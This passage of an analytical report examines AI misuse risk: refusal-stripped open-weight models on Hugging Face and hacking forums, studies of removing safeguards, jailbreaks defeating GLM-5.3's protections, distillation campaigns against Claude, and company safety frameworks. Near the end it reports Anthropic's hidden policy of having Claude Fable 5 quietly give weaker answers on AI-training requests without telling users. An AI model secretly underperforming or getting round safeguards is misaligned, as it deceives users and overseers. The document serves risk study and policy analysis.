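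*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of attacks on real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had gained 57 points over K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. This is probably because attacking software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

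Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid raising the limit of what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, because the unfiltered version would have been ahead of DeepSeek's model and the released one is behind it. But the aim is modest, because the limit rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model. Maier also points out that outsiders can't check the comparison, because the benchmark is Moonshot's own.

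The unfiltered version gives a rough idea of how much hacking skill someone could restore by training the released model on security data. A team that trained the released model mainly to hack might score higher than the unfiltered version's 90.5%, because that version learned from security material within a much broader mix. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much such training would cost. K3's size is a real obstacle, since it has 2.8 trillion weights, about 700 times as many as the largest model in PostTrainBench, and a beginner with an agent and one rented chip could not retrain it.

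OpenAI had also reduced risky material in its training data, with less effect. It roughly halved several sources of biology data for gpt-oss. But with refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Halving the data is a weaker measure than removing it, and reducing data may affect biology skills differently from hacking skills. Wallace and colleagues also saw a possible benefit, which is that an attacker might gain little by adding biology data if having less of it made so little difference.

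Data removal also affects people who use these models to protect software. A security team looking for flaws in its own old code needs many of the same skills as an attacker, and it gets the same model, which solves 81% of the tasks. Moonshot argues that open access helps such teams. A large company could probably buy access to a stronger closed model, but a volunteer who maintains free software might not be able to afford it.

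## Unrestricted models already on offer

OpenAI kept its altered copies of gpt-oss private, but many other people publish theirs. Someone who wants an unrestricted model can download one or pay a monthly fee to use one, without training anything. Any estimate of how much a frontier model's help adds has to use what these ready-made models can do as its baseline.

### Downloads from Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the figure in November in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, written for the AI publication Transformer. Uploaders choose the labels, so the count leaves out unlabelled models and probably includes many variants of the same popular ones. It also doesn't measure how well the models work. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face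 Hid a Windows Trojan*, describes a late November scan of all the site's roughly 3.27 million public model repositories, or about 500 for every labelled model in the July count.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that doesn't refuse harmful requests isn't necessarily designed for any of these, so it's debatable whether the policy covers it. In early October, the company took down an altered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered version from the same uploader stayed up under a name that didn't mention hacking. The uploader claims that this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

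Other people's models remained on Hugging Face even though their descriptions advertised them for attacks. The makers of one say it produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the rest, so outsiders can't tell whether it was following a rule. In July, the company confirmed that it had itself been hit by an attack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*).

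### Subscriptions sold on hacking forums

People who don't want to run a model themselves can rent one. In August, the security company Sophos found a seller on a hacking forum advertising a service that would answer requests without moral or ethical restrictions. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) gives the advertised prices as $35 to $75 a month, though the seller's website listed lower ones. The seller claimed to have developed a model with 120 billion weights. Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

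Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and the service supplied code. Sophos didn't run the code, so the test didn't show whether the malware worked.

Cato Networks, another security company, traced two other tools sold on hacking forums to models from xAI and Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. The Record reports that Cato concluded the sellers were adapting existing models rather than building new ones. An outside expert told The Record that there were hundreds of unrestricted models on the dark web, though it is unclear how many differ in more than name.

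A service that works by evading a mainstream model's refusals can fail as soon as the developer fixes the weakness. Sellers with a private copy of an open-weight model don't have that problem, and Markovic notes that their services therefore last longer.

### Willing models and capable ones

A model that never refuses can still give wrong answers. Removing refusals lets the user access abilities the model already has, but it teaches the model nothing new and can damage other skills if done carelessly.

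David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compared four open-weight models with altered versions of them published by other people. Each model worked as a security agent on 30 small tasks involving flaws that the researchers had planted in a closed test environment. The five kinds of task were finding a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, proving that it could cause harm, confirming that a repair worked, and writing a report. An automatic check determined whether the agent had succeeded.

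Each version made 150 attempts at security tasks, five at each task. Two extra sets of runs, in which one model received different instructions, brought the total to 1,500. David and Gervais also gave every model ordinary coding tasks with no security content. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with coding results from the larger of two task sets.

| Model | Security, original | Security, altered | Coding, original | Coding, altered |
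|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The altered versions of Google's two Gemma models did better at security work, while those of Qwen and Llama did worse. Qwen's drop, from eight successes to three, could easily be chance. Llama's drop is more convincing, because the altered version had largely lost the ability to use its tools. Tool errors ended 124 of its 150 attempts, compared with 35 for the original.

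The Gemma results are only weak evidence that refusals had been holding the models back. Neither version of the 31-billion-weight model refused anything, and telling the original that the work was authorised didn't help. The altered versions were also much better at ordinary coding, where there was nothing to refuse. It is odd for models of this size to score zero on simple coding tasks, as the originals did, so they may have been struggling with the format of the test. David and Gervais acknowledge that the people who altered the models may also have changed more than the refusals. None of the models, original or altered, managed the hardest tasks, which were to prove that a flaw could cause trouble and to confirm that a repair had worked.

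Those are fairly small models, and much stronger ones are free to download. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, researchers at Anthropic found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Removing its refusals did not lower its scores on science questions, according to Vonk's summary of their results, *Open weights, no brakes* (2026).

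The same research shows that a model can be willing to help with an attack without being reliably able to. With its refusals removed, GLM-5.3 went along with the harmful request in all the simulated tests. In a separate test of turning known browser flaws into complete attacks, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. A low success rate is less reassuring in hacking than in chemistry, because an attacker can run the program, see that it fails and ask again. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at 12% each would have a 72% chance of at least one success. In practice, repetition helps less than that because some flaws are much harder than others.

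Evaluators differ on how close GLM-5.3 comes to the best closed models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56 of the 410 attempts, about level with GLM-5.3. CAISI used the same benchmark but gave partial credit and took the best of three tries. Vonk reports that CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the best American model at 100%. On a second benchmark, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

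Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. But CAISI, which has no product to sell, also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and put it about four months behind the best American models. The gap was already shrinking before GLM-5.3 came out. AISI had measured it at six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, and more recently estimated it at four to seven months.

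### Two views of what is scarce

If people can already download a capable, unrestricted model, a frontier model adds little by helping them build another. GLM-5.3 is the best evidence for this view, at least in hacking. A small specialised model would have to beat it at the chosen task to be worth building. The forum services also support this view for people with less skill, who can pay $35 instead of learning to run a model themselves. ReliaQuest, a security company that studied discussions on criminal forums, also found that abusing an existing model is far more realistic for most criminals than building one.

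The opposing view is that unrestricted models are common but mediocre, and that help in making one good at a particular job is scarce. David and Gervais's results fit this view, since the best altered model failed 86% of the time on small tasks with planted flaws. So does the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, in which models whose refusals had already been removed still benefited from a frontier model's harmless answers. The most expensive option from the forum service that Sophos found is a private model trained on the buyer's own data. The seller evidently expects some customers to want more than a general unrestricted model, though the advertisement doesn't show that anyone has bought this option or that it works.

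ReliaQuest's findings could support either view. One forum user explained why nobody had yet built an AI tool specifically for hacking, which might mean that specialised models are hard to make or that criminals manage well enough without them. The lack of known attacks with GLM-5.3 is also ambiguous. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. However, a month is a short time, and an attacker with a private copy leaves no record with a provider. Attackers may also lack something that neither kind of model supplies, such as a way to turn stolen access into money.

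The first view seems stronger for hacking. The second seems stronger for chemistry and biology, where a general model's mistakes are harder to notice and nobody has shown that a free model is as close to the frontier as in hacking. The answer also depends on the person's hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights and needs data-centre equipment. A person can rent this equipment, but doing so costs money and may leave a trail. Someone who wants to work privately on a laptop is limited to models more like the ones David and Gervais tested, and has more to gain from specialising one.

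Even where specialisation is what people lack, a closed frontier model isn't the only source of help, as GLM-5.3-Flash's score on PostTrainBench showed.

### Why researchers and security teams want them

Several studies described earlier depended on models without refusals. Kaunismaa and colleagues started from such models, and Dombrowski and colleagues needed them to measure how much ability the safeguards masked.

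Security teams also have a practical reason to want unrestricted models. David and Gervais argue that engineers often have to reproduce an attack to confirm that a repair stops it, and that a model that sees only the request may refuse. In their own tests, however, refusals were not what limited the main model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, worries about the free distribution of unrestricted models but accepts that they are useful for investigating flaws, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Transformer's findings.

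The developer of a tool for removing refusals told Transformer that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published figures that would confirm or refute it. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can recall a model after its release.

Security teams have an alternative, since OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use their most capable models for this work, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. An established company can probably manage that, but a student or volunteer may not qualify, and some teams can't send a client's code to an outside service. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Transformer that he felt "a bit torn" and would like researchers to look for a middle way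 that lets people customise a model without removing all of its safeguards.

### What a hosting platform could do

Labels are the mildest option. They warn people who might otherwise pick an unrestricted model by mistake, such as a school setting up a homework helper, and they let outsiders count these models. But they don't stop anyone who wants such a model, and they make one easier to find. If a platform began to penalise the labels, uploaders would probably drop them, and the count could fall sharply even though the models remained on the platform.

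A platform can also make people request access. Users already have to accept conditions before they can download the second altered GLM-5.3. If that only means ticking a box, it will deter few people, though it might leave a record that investigators could use later. A proper check on who is asking would stop more people, including anonymous beginners, but it would also delay researchers. The platform would probably have to do the checking, because an uploader who wants a model to spread has little reason to turn people away.

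Removing unrestricted models from hosting sites would mainly limit casual use. Woodward told Transformer that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. People who can't do this themselves would lose an easy source, though anyone who had already downloaded a copy would keep it. Removal can be incomplete even when nobody disputes the reason for it. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled five models that contained hidden malware, two of them advertised as unrestricted, but only after 2,428 downloads, and a copy of one was still available on another site. If ready-made unrestricted models became hard to find, a coding agent's help in making one would provide more uplift than it does now.

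Which models a platform removes matters as much as whether it removes any. A rule against models advertised for attacks is easy to defend, but an uploader can get around it by choosing a name that doesn't mention attacks. A rule against every model without refusals would remove thousands of weak models that researchers use. A platform could instead restrict altered versions of only the most capable models, whatever the uploader calls them. The altered Llama that couldn't use its tools would stay up, and anyone who wanted an altered GLM-5.3 would have to identify themselves. The platform would need to know which original models are capable enough to restrict, and AISI and CAISI already publish assessments of some of the strongest.

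## What companies' safety frameworks test, and what they leave out

AISI and CAISI assess some of the strongest models, but developers do most of the testing before a release. What developers test depends largely on their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling severe risks. These frameworks contain one set of thresholds for help with causing harm and another for speeding up AI research. Both sets could fail to cover help given to an outsider who is building a narrow harmful model.

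### The thresholds that come closest

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists. For the higher threshold, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline does not change as free models improve.

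The policy's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. At double the pace, one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace.

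OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have a similar division. The table paraphrases the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| Company | Closest misuse threshold | Closest AI-research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Replaces all its researchers and engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
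| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | As useful to each OpenAI researcher as a strong mid-career engineer working as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with such weapons, for groups with modest resources, to add severe expected harm | AI progress speeds up substantially compared with the past |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has none, but the company tests hacking ability and publishes the results in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

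Anthropic's misuse thresholds do not exclude cases where someone has Claude clean a dataset, train a small model for a harmful purpose and write the software around it. The policy recommends that developers show that their products won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and building another model is one way of using those products. This route is therefore missing more from the tests than from the policy's wording. But the wording covers only catastrophes, so a tool for fraud or for spying on dissidents would not count, however much Claude had helped to build it.

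The research threshold is much too high to cover this builder, who needs one agent for a day, not the equivalent of a company's research staff. Anthropic came closer in March 2025, when it split its research threshold into two levels and set the lower one at the ability to automate entry-level AI research. The current policy has only the higher level. Even the lower level mainly required Anthropic to explain how it dealt with models that might pursue their own goals, which is a different problem from misuse. Anthropic now writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. A reasonable candidate would be whether a beginner can train a useful specialised model.

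A risk that fits no existing category gets tested only if a company looks for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from established risk management. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores are from before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

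The Shanghai AI Laboratory makes the same division in its testing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats "uncontrolled AI R&D" as a separate category from cyberattacks and biological misuse. The category includes agents that create harmful tools while expanding their own memory and software. That scenario involves an agent that goes wrong by itself, not one that does what a builder with a harmful aim intends.

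Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions safeguards on frontier language-model development, which is closer to the risk discussed here. These safeguards limit what the model will do, and a small specialised model is far from the frontier.

### What the Claude Opus 5.5 card reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the company treated the model as having reached the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one. The company judged the model far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers and found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. It also saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of hacking capability.

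METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for ten working days on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. This task is close to the work of building a specialised model, but METR used it to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, names more of the individual tests. The table combines tests from that card with METR's.

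| Test | Relevance to building a model | Relevance to harm |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT Speedrun, restricted version | Model training | None |
| CoBench | AI research at Anthropic | None |
| SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench | Data scripts and agent software | None |
| Chemical and biological tests | None | Direct help with weapons |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Little | Hacking ability |
| Malicious use of Claude Code | Software | Refusal of malicious coding requests |

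No test named in the two cards' summaries or in the Mythos 5.1 card's contents list has Claude build a second model and then measures the harm that model could do. No test in the contents list is specifically about preparing training data, although general coding tests cover some of the skills needed.

The test of malicious use of Claude Code comes closest to covering both software development and harm. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That is a weakness, but even a perfect score would not show much about how the model would respond to a builder whose requests all look like ordinary programming.

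Anthropic could use its existing tests to measure how much Claude can add to another model's weapons capabilities. Claude, with its normal safeguards, would train an open-weight model on harmless material from a neighbouring field, and Anthropic would run its weapons tests on that model before and after. Kaunismaa and colleagues did much the same for chemistry. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss also measured a model after further training, but OpenAI's own engineers did most of that training.

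A test of the frontier model alone would miss two effects described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The developers of Evo 2, a specialised model of DNA, left sensitive virus data out of its training, but other researchers trained it further and recovered a modest part of the ability that the omission was meant to prevent. Agent software can also bring out help that the underlying model would otherwise restrict.

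### What Anthropic's November statement covers

On 10 November, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

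Others thought Anthropic might have reached the threshold sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected the card's conclusion about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

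This dispute is about how fast one company improves its own models, with its own researchers and computers. An outsider has neither, and what speeds up Anthropic's work may not help a beginner with one rented chip. A model can also be better at training small models than any other known model without coming near the company's definition of automated research. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 well below the threshold in September, and the same model led PostTrainBench in November. The difference between the two abilities is probably larger in Mythos 5.2. METR called it a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because of its performance on the speedrun, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

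Meeting the threshold has some bearing on misuse. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models show that their products don't make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Read literally, this includes users who build other models. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following it alone. The company's own plans for this level cover security, records of its internal development work, checks on Claude's behaviour, and finding ways past its safeguards before others do, though a builder whose requests are all harmless doesn't need to get past them.

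### How trials measure help to people

Tests on models can show that a frontier model is good at building AI models, but not how much it helps a person build them. To measure that, researchers run randomised trials, in which people are assigned by chance to work with or without AI, so that the two groups should differ only in their access to it. If people chose for themselves, the more skilled might prefer AI, and their skill would be mistaken for uplift from AI.

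The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, is the most realistic so far for biology. In it, 153 novices worked on tasks that simulate parts of a virus research workflow, and using mid-2025 models did not significantly change how many completed the core tasks.

By the usual approximation, the true effect could range from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, and a 6-point rise would nearly double the success rate. A trial with a 95% chance of detecting a doubling would need about 530 people in each group, roughly seven times as many as this one had. This trial is still good evidence against a very large effect from those models.

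The trial also can't show whether AI helps people to get hold of equipment, because the participants were given a laboratory. They were novices, and Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In a later analysis that Chan and colleagues describe, researchers argued that such trials exaggerate how much hands-on skill matters, and found that current frontier models can guide a user accurately through a hazardous procedure. That finding doesn't show whether a novice could follow the guidance.

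Two earlier studies also found no significant gain over the internet alone. OpenAI gave 100 people written tasks with or without GPT-4, and RAND had teams plan attacks. The study of written biology tasks described above did find a large gain. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because the studies range from written questions to laboratory work.

Companies' own tests with human participants can be less rigorous. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on difficult research problems with help from Mythos 5.2. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the model's card, graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time without the model. These are estimates and opinions, and a comparison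 with a group working without the model would have been better evidence. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans that teams produced much faster with the model may have been unworkable.

### A trial of building a model

In all these studies, people used AI to do the task itself. A trial of tool-building help would have them use AI to build a specialised model instead. The model could be harmless, such as the shop owner's email sorter, a model that operates an invented piece of software, or one that answers questions about safe laboratory procedures. The organisers should choose tasks for which nobody has published a ready-made dataset, because a harmful task would often lack one too.

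The organisers would first sort participants into three skill levels: people who cannot program, programmers who have never trained a model, and people who have trained several. Within each level, they would randomly assign participants to work with no AI, an open-weight agent, or a frontier agent with its normal safeguards. Everyone would get the same open-weight model to start from, the same computing budget and up to 40 hours. People in the open-weight group should have to set up their agent or find a company that hosts it, because a real builder would have to.

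The main outcome would be the share of participants whose finished model beats the best free model, as downloaded, on a test they never see. The organisers would also record hours, spending and the quality of each finished model.

Comparing the quality of only the finished models could make the AI groups look worse than they are. If only a few people succeed without AI, they are probably the most skilled, and their models may be excellent. One solution is to include everyone in the comparison and give anyone who built nothing better than the free model that model's score, since they would use it instead.

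### Working through one set of results

The figures below are invented. Each group has 600 people, and the free model scores 50 on the hidden test.

| Outcome | No AI | Open-weight agent | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built a better model than the free one | 30 (5%) | 210 (35%) | 270 (45%) |
| Average hours, with 40 for those who failed | 39 | 31 | 27 |
| Average spending per person | $40 | $60 | $90 |
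| Average score of successful models | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| Average score, counting everyone | 51.0 | 57.7 | 60.8 |

The best available alternative to the frontier agent is the open-weight agent, so:

uplift = 45% − 35% = 10 percentage points

With 600 people in each group, the plausible range is about 4 to 16 points. Compared with no AI, the difference would be 40 points. The frontier agent also saved 4 hours per person and raised the average score by 3.1 points, but each successful model cost more, at $200 instead of $171.

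Building a better model is only a step towards doing something with it, so in a second stage, different people would attempt a harmless task with either a specialised model or the free one. Suppose that 30% succeed with the specialised model and 20% with the free one, and that people who failed to build a specialised model use the free one.

frontier agent: 45% × 30% + 55% × 20% = 24.5%

open-weight agent: 35% × 30% + 65% × 20% = 23.5%

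The 10-point uplift in building becomes a 1-point uplift in the final task. Detecting a 1-point difference directly would take about 47,000 people in each group, so measuring the two stages separately and combining the results is much more practical.

That calculation assumes that each person builds a model for private use. If builders publish their models instead, others can use them, so one success is enough. Even at the 5% success rate without AI, the chance that at least one of 100 independent builders succeeds is over 99%. The quality of the best models then matters more than the share of people who succeed, so the organisers should report each group's top scores as well as its averages.

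### Objections to such a trial

At $25 an hour, wages in the invented trial would come to about $1.5 million, and participants' spending would add another $114,000. Without the group that has no AI, the total would fall to just under $1 million, and the trial would still measure the uplift over open-weight agents. That is a lot for a university team but not for a frontier developer. A developer could also test the agents alone first and pay for human participants only if the frontier agent did clearly better.

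A more serious objection is that results on harmless tasks may not predict results on harmful ones. Someone with a harmful aim may be more determined than a paid volunteer, or may avoid a frontier agent for fear of discovery. The frontier agent might also refuse some of the work once it had seen the data. Choosing tasks without public data makes the trial more realistic in one respect, and refusals matter less for the many steps that look the same whatever the purpose. Because the other differences remain, the trial would be better for comparing how much each agent helps than for estimating how many people would succeed at something harmful.

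Participants might also use prohibited tools. If one in five people in the open-weight group secretly used the frontier agent, that group's success rate would rise from 35% to 37%, and the measured uplift would fall from 10 percentage points to 8. Supervised computers would prevent most of this, but they would cost more and make the work less like what someone does at home.

The results would also become outdated quickly, because an open-weight agent released during the trial might already match the trial's frontier agent. The success rate with the frontier agent would still be useful as a rough forecast of what people will soon be able to do with an open-weight one. If the organisers kept the tasks and hidden tests secret, they could repeat the trial with newer agents, although people recruited a year later would probably be more used to working with AI.

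## Anthropic's limits on help with training language models

A trial like this would show how much a frontier agent helps people build their own models. Anthropic has already limited some of that help, mainly out of concern about rival companies rather than someone building a small harmful model.

The limits followed a dispute over distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of training their models on Claude's answers without permission, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

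| Company | Exchanges | What it collected, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, reworded political questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, image tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic says the pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns, because variations of one prompt would arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers made this pattern harder to detect. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the data-collection requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

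Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own services. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check the figures.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a February memo to members of the US House of Representatives, according to the website Dear Hueman. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of words, since late 2024, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Two days later, Anthropic published a longer report that named seven companies. Moonshot had denied distillation in July, and China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations a smear, according to the Japanese site Timewell.

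Anthropic's figures give limited support to the claim about strategy, because DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in the table. However, reasoning and grades can be much more useful to a developer than ordinary answers, and the agencies also counted collection from GPT, Gemini and Grok.

### The safety argument and the commercial one

Anthropic argues that illicit copies are dangerous because they lack the original's safeguards. They certainly lack its filters and account checks, which run on Anthropic's systems. A copy could learn to refuse requests if the collected answers included refusals, but a company that wants Claude's coding skill will mostly collect answers to coding questions. Anthropic first writes that such models "lack necessary safeguards", then, more cautiously, that they are "unlikely to retain" them. It gives no refusal rates for the three companies' models.

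A copy can also have its own restrictions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders so DeepSeek could train its own models to avoid these subjects.

Losing customers to a copy hurts Anthropic even if the copy is safe. Other people are worse off only if the copied skill is dangerous and the copy is easier to misuse than models that are already available. Coding is valuable and also useful for hacking, so the same exchanges can support both the commercial complaint and the safety complaint. Anthropic also used the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, which would slow its competitors as well as limit the spread of dangerous models. Fortune (2026) compared the accusations with Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison is relevant to whether Anthropic is well placed to complain about copying,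 but not to how safe the copies are.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which was open only to vetted partners, but Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. If a classifier detected hacking, risky biology or chemistry, or attempted distillation, the request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice.

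Anthropic treated requests for help with developing frontier language models differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card's examples: pipelines for pretraining (the first, general stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable would still answer such requests, but less well, and the user would not find out. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to do this partly by altering requests and partly by steering, which means adjusting a model's internal calculations while it writes.

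Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000, and that these would come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage that Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces. The average hides a heavy effect on a few customers. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests and used Claude as much as anyone else, the limit would affect 30% of their traffic:

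0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

If they used Claude ten times as much as the average customer, the share would be 3%. Either figure would matter a good deal to a laboratory that relied on Claude for research.

In the system card, Anthropic says it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and about helping other developers build systems that were as risky as its own but lacked comparable safeguards. It was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the developers it worried about most to ignore those terms.

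Anthropic later explained the secrecy in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms.

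Probing is a real problem. A technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards led to US export controls on the model soon after its release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

### Objections and the reversal

The hidden limit drew protests within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in this way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, objected that researchers using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser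 on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies.

Critics also worried that academics could no longer test the model properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A researcher who got a poor answer wouldn't know whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic's limits had weakened the answer. Users also couldn't report false alarms, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding out whether they were really rare.

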